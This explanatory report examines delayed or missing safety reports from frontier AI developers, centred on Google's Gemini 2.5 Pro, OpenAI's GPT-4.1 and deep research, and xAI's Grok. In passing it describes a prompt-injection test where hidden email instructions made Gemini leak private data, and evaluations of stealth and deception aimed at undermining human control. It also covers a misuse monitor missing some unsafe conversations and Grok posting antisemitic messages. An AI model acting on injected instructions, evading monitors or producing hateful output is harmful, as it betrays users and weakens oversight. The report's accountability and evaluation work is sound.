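# Declining safety reporting at leading AI developers and the response of safety researchers

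## What is a safety report, and what did developers promise to publish?

A safety report is a document in which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model describes how it tested the model for risk and what it found. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the other companies that build frontier models, meaning models at or near the highest capability available at the time, usually call these reports "model cards" or "system cards". Outsiders depend on them because the developers run many of the tests themselves, on models that nobody else can use yet. In 2023 and 2024 most of these companies voluntarily promised governments that they would report publicly on their models. Legal duties to report came only later. Since 2024 critics have documented reports that came late, contained little or never appeared, while some developers' reports have grown much longer.

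### From model card to system card

The older form is the model card, a short document that *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Spitzer, Raji and colleagues, 2019) recommended developers attach to the models they release. Organisations were already using trained models to predict recidivism and health risks, but prospective users had no good way to find out where a model performed badly. The proposed card had nine sections, including intended use, evaluation data, metrics, and results for separate demographic groups. *Aspirations and Practice of Model Documentation* (2022) recounts that the proposal came with two sample cards, one for a program that detects smiles and one for a program that detects toxic language. Each program does one job, and a few tables of error rates describe it fairly well. Harm was a small part of the card. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) lists "risks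 and harms" as one of five subheadings under ethical considerations.

People can use a chatbot for many tasks, so its error rate on one of them is a poor guide to what they might do with it. By the time OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, developers had begun to publish system cards, which cover the product and its safeguards as well as the model. These still addressed bias but gave much more space to misuse than earlier reports had.

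The testing behind a present-day card usually starts during training, when the developer saves successive versions of the model, called checkpoints, and tests several of them. Some tests concern behaviour, such as whether the model refuses to give illicit advice. Red-teamers, people whose task is to provoke harmful output, look for ways around the refusals. Other tests are dangerous-capability evaluations, which measure whether the model could help someone cause severe harm, for example with a biological weapon or a cyberattack. On these evaluations, a model that refuses to answer scores the same as one that does not know the answer, so developers often test a "helpful-only" variant, which they have trained to comply with any request.

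The developer then compares the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability it set in advance in its safety framework (its standing policy on dangerous capabilities). A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safeguards. Someone inside the company signs off on the comparison, and the company publishes a summary.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones, because solving a problem shows that a model is able to solve it. A model that fails may lack the ability, or the testers may have used poor instructions, too few attempts or the wrong tools. A finding that a model is below a threshold is therefore only as reliable as the testers' effort to show that the model is above it.

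### An example: OpenAI's card for o3 and o4-mini

For example, in its system card for o3 and o4-mini, dated 16 April 2025, OpenAI (2025) reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group had determined that neither model reached the "High" threshold in any of three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The categories and the threshold come from OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. The company was applying the framework's second version for the first time. In biology, a model reaches High if it can meaningfully help novices create known biological threats.

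OpenAI ran tests throughout training and on intermediate checkpoints, then ran a final round of automated tests on the launch candidates, the versions it intended to release. It reported four tests for biology.

| Test | Task | Result | Human comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Supply sensitive information on five stages of making a biological threat | Helpful-only variants scored above 20% on every stage; launch candidates refused all operational planning | None reported |
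| Virology troubleshooting | Answer 350 unpublished multiple-choice questions on laboratory problems | All models beat the human average | Average 40% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Explain how to repair faulty laboratory protocols (108 questions) | All models fell below the expert consensus; only helpful-only o3 with web browsing was not below the median expert | Consensus 54%, median 42% (19 PhD scientists) |
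| Tacit knowledge | Answer questions that are obscure to anyone outside the field or without hands-on experience | Both models fell below the expert consensus but beat the 80th-percentile expert | Consensus 80%, 80th percentile 63% |

These scores alone do not determine whether the models fall below High. The models beat four in five PhD experts on one test but mostly trailed the median expert on another. OpenAI wrote that several of its biology evaluations placed its models "on the cusp" of giving novices the kind of help that defines High, and that it expected them to reach that level in the near future. The card includes OpenAI's judgment that the models were still below High and summaries of the evidence, but no rule for getting from the scores to that judgment.

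The same gap is plainer in the cybersecurity section. OpenAI wrote that neither model could "sufficiently succeed" in professional-level hacking challenges, but gave no figure in the card for what would have been sufficient. With twelve attempts at each challenge, o3 completed 59% of them and o4-mini 41%. A second test gives firmer support because its outcome is close to yes or no. Neither model could carry out a complete attack on either of two simulated networks unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution code. Pattern Labs, a security firm with early access, also found that o3 solved none of the firm's four hard challenges and would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker.

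On self-improvement, o3 reproduced 44% of a sample of code changes made by OpenAI staff and completed 18% of the work in a test of replicating published AI research. OpenAI took the weak results on open-ended tasks as a sign that the models lacked the abilities for a High rating. That is plausible, but OpenAI again did not state the cut-off for that rating.

To check the central finding, an outsider would need the scores that would have counted as High, the advisory group's reasons and any dissent within it, and enough detail about the testing to judge how far the results understate the models' capabilities. The card does not provide these. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound and acknowledges that further prompting or training could reveal more capability. The outsider would also need the test questions, or assurance from someone independent who has seen them. Developers have good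 reason to keep the questions private, because published questions can end up in a later model's training data and some of the biology questions are sensitive.

External evaluators could fill part of the gap. METR, a research nonprofit that measures how well models work on their own, spent 15 days testing earlier checkpoints of both models, saw some of OpenAI's internal results, and published its own report. It did not think o3 posed significant catastrophic risks, but it warned that outsiders can give only limited assurances by testing a finished model. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, withheld its detailed results on strategic deception because those tests were still private. The American and British government institutes for AI safety also had early access. OpenAI lists the subjects they were to test but reports none of their findings.

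Because OpenAI rated the model "below High", its framework did not require a Safeguards Report. OpenAI still described its main protection against biological misuse, a monitoring program that can block the model's answers. In a simulation on 309 unsafe conversations that red-teamers had flagged, the monitor missed four. The simulation did not include attackers who change their approach after being blocked, for whom OpenAI relies on human monitoring. The threshold decision, which is the part outsiders are least able to check, therefore also determines how much OpenAI must document about its safeguards.

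### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The companies made their public promises on three occasions, and the wording differs in ways that matter later.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments at the White House in July 2023. The sixth of the eight commitments in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) is to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". The reports should include the safety evaluations, the limitations that affect appropriate use, a discussion of societal risks such as bias, and the results of adversarial testing. For dangerous capabilities, companies need to publish only what it is responsible to disclose.

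Commitments that mention particular models apply only to those "within scope", meaning "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The text gives GPT-4, Claude 2 and PaLM 2 among its examples of that frontier. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, drew attention to this clause in the same month. A model that only equals its best rival is out of scope. It is also unclear whether "current" refers to July 2023, which would put nearly every major model since then in scope, or to the day of each release, which would cover only a new industry leader. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, took it to mean the state of the art at the time of release, which is probably how most readers would understand it. "Overall more powerful" is also undefined, so a company whose model leads on some tests and trails on others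 can dispute whether it is in scope.

Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024. For the September round, the White House changed which models the commitments cover. Its *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) applies to models that are more powerful overall than the best existing model of the company making the commitment. Without this change, a company well behind the leaders would have promised almost nothing. The September text does not mention the first seven companies, so it is unclear whether the new definition covers them too. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, did not sign in any of these rounds.

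The signatories meant the commitments to last until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which scores companies on the commitments, notes that nobody revoked them, although the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI.

The G7 governments followed in October 2023 with the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. Under its third action, developers should publish transparency reports with "meaningful information" for all new significant releases of advanced AI systems. The reports should cover similar topics to those in the White House text, plus risks to human rights. The code applies whether or not a model is more capable than the current frontier. Developers should also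 keep the reports up to date, a point absent from the White House text. The code is otherwise the loosest of the three undertakings. It is voluntary guidance that organisations "may endorse", and it has no list of signatories.

Google was among the companies that committed to follow the code, according to Nolan and Kahn. The closest thing to an official list comes from the OECD (2025), the intergovernmental body that runs a reporting scheme for the code. In February 2025, it named 13 companies that had pledged to complete its first questionnaire, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. The questionnaire covers a company's risk management practices, so it is no substitute for a report on a particular model. Inside Privacy's *OECD Launches Voluntary Reporting Framework on AI Risk Management Practices* explains that OECD staff do not audit the substance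 of the answers and only check that every question has an answer and that the links work.

The third undertaking, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, dates from the AI Seoul Summit of 21 May 2024. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* lists sixteen signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI from the United States, and Cohere, G42, Mistral AI, Naver, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai from other countries. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, four more companies joined later. This is the only one of the three undertakings that xAI signed.

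At Seoul the companies mainly promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Their promises about individual models were less direct. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as archived by AGORA, repeats the heading of the White House commitment in its preamble: the companies will publicly report capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses. In paragraph I they promise to assess the risks of a frontier model before they deploy it. In paragraph VII they promise "public transparency" on how they carry out this and their other commitments, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information to a disproportionate degree. They should still share any details they withhold from the public with trusted parties such as their home governments. In paragraph VIII they promise to explain how, "if at all", governments,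 academics and other outsiders take part in the risk assessment.

The Seoul text contains no explicit promise of one report per release, so xAI has promised the public less in writing than OpenAI or Google has. However, the Seoul definition of frontier AI is broader than the White House's July 2023 definition. It includes models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, so a model counts even if it only equals its rivals.

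### What the texts leave open

None of the three undertakings sets a deadline, so a company that publishes its report six weeks after release has broken no express term. The White House signatories promised reports for their releases but did not say when the reports would appear. The best evidence for an early date is in the introduction to the July 2023 text, which describes a duty to make sure that products are safe "before introducing them to the public" and counts publishing the test results as part of that duty. Publication at or before release is the natural reading, since people decide in the first weeks whether to adopt a model.

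The White House and G7 texts also set no minimum content. They list topics that a report should include, and a sentence or two on each would arguably satisfy them. No company has to state which checkpoint it tested, what score would have crossed a threshold, or who made the decision. Each company also decides what falls under the exceptions for sensitive findings and commercial information, even though it benefits from disclosing less.

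The third gap is that none of the texts defines "release". Companies put models out as previews, as experiments, to paying customers first, or as updates under an old name. The campaign group PauseAI recounts in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that in April 2025 Google's head of product for Gemini said Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because it was an "experimental" release, although anyone could use the model for free. The White House reporting promise covers only public releases, so it excludes internal deployment, which is a developer's use of a model for its own work.

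Nobody was responsible for resolving such disputes. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House commitments for being vaguely worded and lacking any monitoring mechanism. Without one, the job of comparing developers' promises with their practice fell to journalists, researchers and campaigners.

They have found four kinds of failure. A report can be missing altogether, or it can come late, as when OpenAI released its deep research tool weeks before the system card, according to Nolan and Kahn. It can contain too little evidence for a reader to check its conclusions, which was the complaint about Meta's report on Llama 4. It can also describe a different model from the one in use, which is easy to overlook because developers keep changing models after release. In the o3 and o4-mini system card, for example, OpenAI compared the new models with the latest version of its older model o1 and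 cautioned that the figures might differ slightly from those it published at o1's launch. The o1 that people were using in April 2025 may therefore have differed slightly from the model described in its own system card.

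## What happened with the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro?

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is the best-documented case of a late safety report. The model became available on 25 March 2025. Google published a first model card on 16 April, its first dangerous-capability results on 28 April and a longer technical report on 17 June. The case also started a dispute about whether a company owes the public a report on a model it calls "experimental".

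### The release and the first card

Google released the model as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental" without publishing any safety results. Paying subscribers and developers got access first, and free users got it four days later, according to 9to5Google, a news site that covers the company. In a post quoted by TIME, Google wrote that it wanted the model in more people's hands "asap". It also advertised that the model led rival systems by "meaningful margins".

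Over the next ten days Google gave two explanations. On 2 April a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, the division that develops Gemini, told Fortune magazine that Google had tested the model internally before release and that a report was "forthcoming". On 3 April Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told the news site TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was experimental. By TIME's account, she said Google had already run safety tests. Google aimed to release the model in a limited way, collect feedback, improve it, and then publish a model card at the production launch.

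Nolan and Kahn also asked whether the British or American government had tested the model. Google did not answer, although it had given earlier Gemini models to the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government's body for testing frontier models.

The first edition of Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It is about seven pages long and mostly covers training, hardware and benchmark scores. The safety section gives five numerical results, each as a difference from the older Gemini 1.5 Pro. For example, the new model's rate of breaking Google's content rules in text conversations was 3.6 percentage points lower. Google did not give the older model's rate, so readers could not work out how often the new one broke the rules.

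The model card included no results on dangerous capabilities. Google listed tests under its Frontier Safety Framework among the evaluations it had carried out, and promised a separate report "coming soon". The card did not mention any testers from outside the company.

Kevin Bankston, an adviser on AI governance at the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the documentation "meager" and saw in it "a race to the bottom on AI safety and transparency", Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported the next day in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*. He suggested that results were missing either because Google had not finished its tests or because it had a new policy of withholding them until a model's full release. He was also uneasy about Google's plan to publish a detailed report only "once per model family". Developers often adapt a model for special uses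 such as coding, and the adapted versions can behave very differently from the original. Google replied that it was "inaccurate" to suggest it had reneged on its commitments.

### What the later documents added

Google expanded the card to 17 pages on 28 April, 34 days after the release. The 9 May edition of the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) also covers that month's updated version of the model. In that edition, Google compares test results in four domains with its capability thresholds, which it calls "critical capability levels". The table gives the results for the March version and lists the two cyberattack thresholds separately.

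| Domain | What would reach Google's threshold | Result | Google's finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Significant help to a poorly resourced actor, substantially raising its ability to cause mass casualties | More detailed answers than earlier models, but no consistent help through the key bottlenecks | Not reached |
| Cyberattack, automated | A drastic cut in the cost of complete attacks on weakly protected organisations | Solved 1 of 13 hard challenges in an older set of tests | Not reached |
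| Cyberattack, assisted | At least a tenfold cut in the cost of high-impact attacks | Solved 4 of 12 hard and 11 of 28 medium challenges in a new set of tests | Not reached, but early-warning level reached |
| AI research | Full automation of AI research at a competitive cost, or a substantial acceleration of AI progress | Average score of 0.73 on a scale set by a good human-written solution | Not reached |
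| Deception | Enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google could not rule out the model undermining human control | Solved 2 of 5 stealth and 2 of 11 situational-awareness challenges | Not reached |

The most important result was that Gemini 2.5 Pro passed Google's "alert threshold" for assisting cyberattacks. Google sets an alert threshold well below each capability threshold. If a model stays under the alert, Google assumes that no model it develops before the next round of tests will reach the capability threshold. After Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert, Google concluded that a revision in the next few months could reach the capability threshold, and it began testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards. Google had been offering the model to free users for about a month when this became public.

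Some findings rest on less evidence than the table suggests. Google had no dedicated test for whether the model could accelerate AI progress. It answered "likely no" in the text of the card but entered "not reached" in the summary table. The research score is also hard to interpret. Google recalculated the average of 0.73 for the May edition, but the text still puts the model at roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on the same tests.

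Google wrote in the May edition of the card that "third party external testers" had examined the model for weapons-related risks, including chemical ones, but it did not name them or report what they found. The omission matters most for chemical weapons because Google's own expert-graded questions did not cover chemistry, so the card's only evidence on chemical risks is a set of multiple-choice scores.

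Press accounts differ on how late the June report was. Nolan (2025) wrote in August, in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, that the longer report seemed to arrive in late June, "months after the full version was released". The dates do not support this. At the start of June, Google still called its newest version a preview and said it would become the "generally available, stable version" in a couple of weeks. Roboflow, which sells access to the model, dates the stable release to 17 June, the same date given on Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). "Late June" may refer to the last edition of the model card, which Google dates to 27 June.

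The technical report was on time by Google's own schedule, since Google had promised it for after general availability, but it came out 84 days after the public first got access to the model. It counts as late if measured from first access, but not if measured from when Google removed the "preview" label.

The new material in June included tests relevant to everyday use. In one, Google hid malicious instructions in an email and had the model summarise it. The model sent private information to the attacker in 31% to 64% of 500 simulated cases, depending on the method of attack. Gemini 1.5 Pro had done considerably worse, but anyone who had let the new model handle email since March would have wanted to know this earlier.

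The reported improvement in content safety also changed between documents. In the April card, the March version's rate of rule-breaking in text was 3.6 points lower than Gemini 1.5 Pro's. The gap for the same version was 7.0 points in the May edition, and the gap for the stable version was 0.9 points in June. Google had revised its automated tests in between and warned readers not to compare the figures, so they do not show whether the model became safer over those months.

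One of Bankston's two explanations, that Google's policy was to wait for full release, fits the technical report. It cannot explain the initially missing capability results, which Google published seven weeks before general availability. The later documents give some support to his other explanation, that the tests were unfinished. In the April card, Google wrote that it had run its evaluations "prior to release". Google removed those words from the May edition and explained that its tests of Gemini 2.0 had made it confident that Gemini 2.5 was unlikely to reach any capability threshold.

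The changed wording in the May edition may mean that Google released the model before finishing its dangerous-capability tests. Google's framework would have permitted this, because Google tests at regular intervals and after exceptional jumps in capability, and does not promise a full round for every model. However, the change may be ordinary editing, since the May edition covers two versions of the model. Google did not date the tests in either edition, so it is unclear whether they were finished before the release.

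### The protest and the lawmakers' letter

PauseAI campaigned publicly over the delay. In *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, it announced a protest for 30 June 2025 and expected more than 100 people, which would have made it the group's largest so far. Protesters staged a mock trial outside Google DeepMind's London office, according to Briefly's press summary, *Protesters accuse Google of breaking its promises on AI safety*. One protester argued that letting Google break its word would signal to other developers that safety promises are unimportant.

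On 29 August, PauseAI's British branch released an open letter from 60 members of the UK Parliament from several parties. The signatories included the former defence secretary Des Browne, the digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron and the Bishop of Oxford, Steven Croft. They accused Google of a "failure to honour" the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit and of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected to the delay, the sparse first model card and Google's refusal to say whether government bodies had tested the model.

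According to Nolan, they also demanded that Google define deployment as the point when the public can access a model, publish safety reports on a set timetable for all future releases, and name, for each release, the government agencies and independent testers involved and the dates of their testing. PauseAI's UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that the group was concerned about other companies too and had chosen Google because DeepMind is headquartered in London.

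Google answered that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul. A spokesperson said its models undergo "rigorous safety checks, including by UK AISI and other third-party testers", and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception". Google also told TIME that the outside testers included Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But it acknowledged that UK AISI had received the model only after the release on 25 March. The statement about rigorous checks was therefore accurate, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that UK AISI had checked the model before its release.

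### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

The charge of lateness is debatable under the Seoul text, because it sets no deadline and Google did publish a report after 22 days and a fuller one after 34. The charge is stronger under the White House commitments, which tie reports to public releases. Google could hardly claim that those commitments didn't cover the model, because it had advertised the model as ahead of its competitors.

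PauseAI also accuses Google of violating the "spirit" of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, because the first model card was published late and mentioned no outside testers. This charge is weaker than it looks, since paragraph I does not mention publication and calls for companies to consider external evaluations only "as appropriate". Google says that it tested the model before release. If the dangerous-capability tests came later, Google would have to argue that its results for Gemini 2.0 were a sufficient assessment. That would be a poor argument, because the new model went on to pass an early-warning level, but the text does not rule it out.

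UK AISI's late access does not breach the wording either. The paragraphs at issue do not require a company to give a particular institute a model before release. The promise to share withheld details with a company's home government does not apply to UK AISI, because Google's home government is the United States. The practical loss is still considerable, because whatever the institute found could not have affected the decision to release the model in March.

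Google's silence about outside testers is the clearest breach. Paragraph VIII, on the role of outsiders in assessing risk, includes the words "if at all", so Google could have met it even by saying that no outsiders had taken part. Google did not mention outside testers in the first model card and did not answer when Nolan and Kahn asked about governments. According to PauseAI, none of the documents Google published up to June settled the matter. The answer came through a magazine in late August, five months after the release.

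Google could reply that paragraph VIII sets no deadline and describes risk assessment in general, without requiring a separate explanation for each model. But on that reading, a company could refuse indefinitely to say who had tested the model people were using, and the promise would mean very little. The lawmakers did ask for more than the text requires in one respect, since Google could have explained how outsiders were involved without naming every private firm or giving the dates of its tests.

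### Is "experimental" a defensible exemption?

Doshi's argument has some merit. Developers learn from early users, and a full report soon goes out of date if they replace the version it covers within weeks. Google revised Gemini 2.5 Pro in May and again in June. If every small trial required a long report, companies might run fewer trials and find fewer problems before the main launch.

By the time Doshi said the March release was meant to be limited, Google had already opened the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions by TIME's account. A model can give the same help with a cyberattack whatever its label. Early users also need to know about a model's weaknesses more than later users do, because the developer has had less time to fix them.

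The "Experimental" and "Preview" labels referred to the same stage of the model. Google had renamed the product "Preview" by the time it published the April card, but the Google benchmark scores in that card come from the experimental version of 25 March. Google states in a footnote to the May edition that the model it had previously called "Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview" would now appear as "Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental (03-25)". If the tests were complete in March, as Doshi said, Google could have published the same short card on the day of release and updated it later, as it did with the April card.

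The exemption also has no fixed end, because a company decides for itself when a model stops being experimental, and some models never do. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, the company's list of its safety reports, has no card for Gemini 2.0 Pro. According to a footnote, Google released it "as an experimental model only".

The exemption is not defensible for a model that anyone can use, but it is reasonable for a trial in which the developer controls who takes part. Google ran such a trial in May 2025 for Deep Think, an extended reasoning mode of Gemini 2.5 Pro. IT Brief New Zealand reported that the company gave it to "trusted testers" first and took extra time for safety evaluations. The lawmakers' definition of deployment would not require a report for such a trial, but it would have required one for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March.

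## Which other models were released with a late report or none?

OpenAI and xAI, like Google, have released models to the public before publishing a safety report on them, and some models never got one. The best-known cases are OpenAI's deep research tool, its GPT-4.1 model and xAI's Grok 4, all from the first seven months of 2025.

The table covers 28 of the main releases by five developers since May 2024 and leaves out most minor versions. The publication lag is the time from the day the first users got access, whatever the company called the release, to the first safety report of any length. "Not established" means that a date is unconfirmed, not that the report is missing.

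| Developer | Model | First available | First safety report | Publication lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 8 August 2024 | 87 days |
| OpenAI | o1 | 5 December 2024 | 5 December 2024 | 0 |
| OpenAI | Deep research | 2 February 2025 | 25 February 2025 | 23 days |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.5 | 27 February 2025 | 27 February 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | No report |
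| OpenAI | o3 and o4-mini | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 7 August 2025 | 0 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 3 September 2026 | Published, date not established | Not established |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Pro | 5 February 2025 | None | No report |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April 2025 | 22 days |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 18 November 2025 | 0 |
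| Google | Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September 2026 (announced, restricted access) | Not established | Not established |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 20 June 2024 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 24 February 2025 | 24 February 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 22 May 2025 | 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 16 April 2026 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 23 July 2024 | 0 |
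| Meta | Llama 4 | 5 April 2025 | 5 April 2025 | 0 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Not established | Not established |
| xAI | Grok-2 | 13 August 2024 | None by July 2025 | No report |
| xAI | Grok 3 | 17 February 2025 | None by July 2025 | No report |
| xAI | Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | By 20 August 2025 | At most 42 days |
| xAI | Grok 4 Fast | 19 September 2025 | 19 September 2025 | 0 |
| xAI | Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 | 0 |
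| xAI | Grok 4.20 | Before 7 April 2026 | 7 April 2026 | Late, length not established |
| xAI | Grok 4.3 | 30 April 2026 | Published, date not established | Not established |
| xAI | Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| xAI | Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | 0 |

Most of these dates come from the developers. But the release date of Grok 4.5 comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and the release date of Grok 4.3 comes from *Grok 4.3*, a page by the model-testing company Vals AI. Both dates for Claude Opus 4.7 come from AllThings.How's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*. The release dates of GPT-6 Astra, Muse Spark and Gemini 4 Argon come from news reports by AFP, Axios and 9to5Google.

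Two of the reports without a date certainly exist. *Deployment safety*, OpenAI's list of its system cards, includes an addendum to the GPT-6 Astra card. *Grok 4.3*, Microsoft's catalogue page for customers who rent the model, refers readers to xAI's model card.

### Lags by year and by company

The longest confirmed lag, GPT-4o's 87 days in 2024, is also the oldest. The other confirmed lags of more than a week all belong to models released between February and July 2025, and the longest since then is six days. This is only weak evidence of improvement, because most of the missing entries in the table are in 2026 and xAI's card for Grok 4.20 was late by an unknown number of days.

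The differences between companies are clearer. Anthropic published a report on the day of release for all four of its models in the table. Meta did the same for both Llama models, publishing each model card alongside files that anyone could download. Short reports are easier to publish on time, and Meta's card for Llama 4 drew complaints that it contained too little. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, is 232 pages long.

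OpenAI and Google have mixed records. From the end of 2024, OpenAI published reports on release day for the models it presented as major advances, and its late or missing reports were for releases it presented as less significant. xAI published no reports at first, but now usually publishes them within a week of release.

An average lag for each company would be misleading because it would leave out models with no report. The table makes Google's reporting look better than it was, because it counts the first Gemini 2.5 Pro card, which had no results on dangerous capabilities.

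Late reporting began before 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it wrote in the announcement that the model did not score above "Medium" risk for cybersecurity, weapons, persuasion or autonomy. It did not publish the system card with the evidence for those ratings until August, almost three months later.

### Deep research

OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. The tool spends up to half an hour searching the web and then writes a report with citations. It ran on a version of o3, a model that OpenAI had announced but not yet released. OpenAI published the system card 23 days later, on the day it extended the tool to its cheaper plans.

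In the card, OpenAI wrote that it had done safety testing and internal reviews before offering the tool to its first subscribers. If so, it had results by 2 February but did not publish them until the wider launch. The important results included a "Medium" cybersecurity rating for deep research, whereas OpenAI had rated o3-mini, released two days before the tool, "Low". OpenAI also warned that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, and it repeated this warning in the o3 card in April.

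Anyone willing to pay $200 could use the tool before OpenAI published the card, and that price would hardly deter someone who was planning an attack. A subscription on open sale is also very likely a public release under the White House commitments. The argument for waiting is that the high price kept the first group of users small, so most people got the card and the tool together. OpenAI in effect treated the second stage of the launch as the point when a card was due, as Google did a month later when it promised a card for Gemini 2.5 Pro's production release.

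### GPT-4.1 and the "not a frontier model" argument

Unlike in the other cases, OpenAI openly decided not to publish a card for GPT-4.1. It launched this family of models on Monday 14 April 2025 and advertised that they beat some of its existing models on certain tests, particularly in programming. It had still not published a card by Tuesday morning. OpenAI's spokesperson Shaokyi Amdo told TechCrunch that the company would not release a separate one because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model", according to an extract of the report on the news site AllSides.

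Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, objected in the same TechCrunch report, arguing that system cards are the industry's main tool for showing what safety testing a company has done. Publishing them is voluntary, so each company can decide whether and when to do it. Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, a policy group, said GPT-4.1's better performance made a report more important, since more capable models can pose greater risks.

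OpenAI explained its position more fully a month later, when it added GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, wrote on X that the model offered no new ways of interacting with it and was no more intelligent than o3. He said the safety considerations were substantial but different from those for a frontier model.

This argument is reasonable for catastrophic risks. OpenAI had tested o3 and found it below the "High" threshold, so the less capable GPT-4.1 was unlikely to reach it. But the argument was much weaker on the day GPT-4.1 was released, because OpenAI didn't release o3 and its system card until two days later, on 16 April. GPT-4.1's first users therefore had no published results for the stronger model to rely on.

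Heidecke's argument also has little bearing on everyday safety, because a less capable model can be easier to trick or more willing to help with a harmful request. Later that April, TechCrunch reported that SplxAI, which sells security testing, had run about 1,000 simulated cases and found that GPT-4.1 strayed off topic and permitted deliberate misuse more often than GPT-4o. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but a system card would normally have included OpenAI's own figures for comparison.

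OpenAI's White House promise covered models more powerful than the "current" frontier, so whether OpenAI broke it depends on which date "current" refers to. GPT-4.1 was clearly more powerful than GPT-4, one of the models that defined the frontier when the promise was made in July 2023, but it probably did not surpass the best models available at its release in April 2025. OpenAI in effect used the later date. The looser G7 code has no exemption for models that do not surpass the frontier.

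OpenAI does not seem to have applied the exemption consistently since then. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) names a GPT-5 model as the successor to GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest GPT-4.1 model, and includes some test results for the new model. By autumn 2026, OpenAI's list of system cards also included addenda for smaller updates such as GPT-6.1 Terra. The list does not show which models lack a report, but by then OpenAI was documenting releases much less prominent than GPT-4.1 had been.

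### The Safety Evaluations Hub

On 14 May 2025, the day GPT-4.1 reached ChatGPT, OpenAI also launched a web page called the Safety Evaluations Hub. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* describes the page as a response to claims that the company did not take safety seriously. The page shows how OpenAI's models performed on tests of harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), hallucinations, and whether the model obeys the right party when instructions conflict.

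The hub's main advantage is that OpenAI can update it. OpenAI explains in its *Safety evaluations hub* that system cards describe a model at launch, while the hub lets the company share results "on an ongoing basis". The hub included GPT-4.1, so users could at last see some of OpenAI's safety results for that model.

However, the hub is a poor substitute for a system card. It has no results from dangerous-capability evaluations, so it provides no evidence for OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 did not pose the risks of a frontier model. OpenAI also set no deadline for updating the page, promising only to do so "periodically".

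Some of the tests may also be too easy. OpenAI took the hub's evaluations from its own system cards. In the GPT-5 card, it acknowledged that recent models scored almost perfectly on its standard test for disallowed content. The test no longer gave a useful signal, and OpenAI planned to stop publishing it.

### Grok 4

xAI unveiled Grok 4 on the evening of 9 July 2025. On the previous day, an earlier version of Grok had posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". Elon Musk and his team did not mention the episode in their hour-long demonstration, according to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025). The software developer Simon Willison noticed at once that the new model had no model card. Willison (2025) made the remark while complaining that such mistakes cost xAI the trust of developers.

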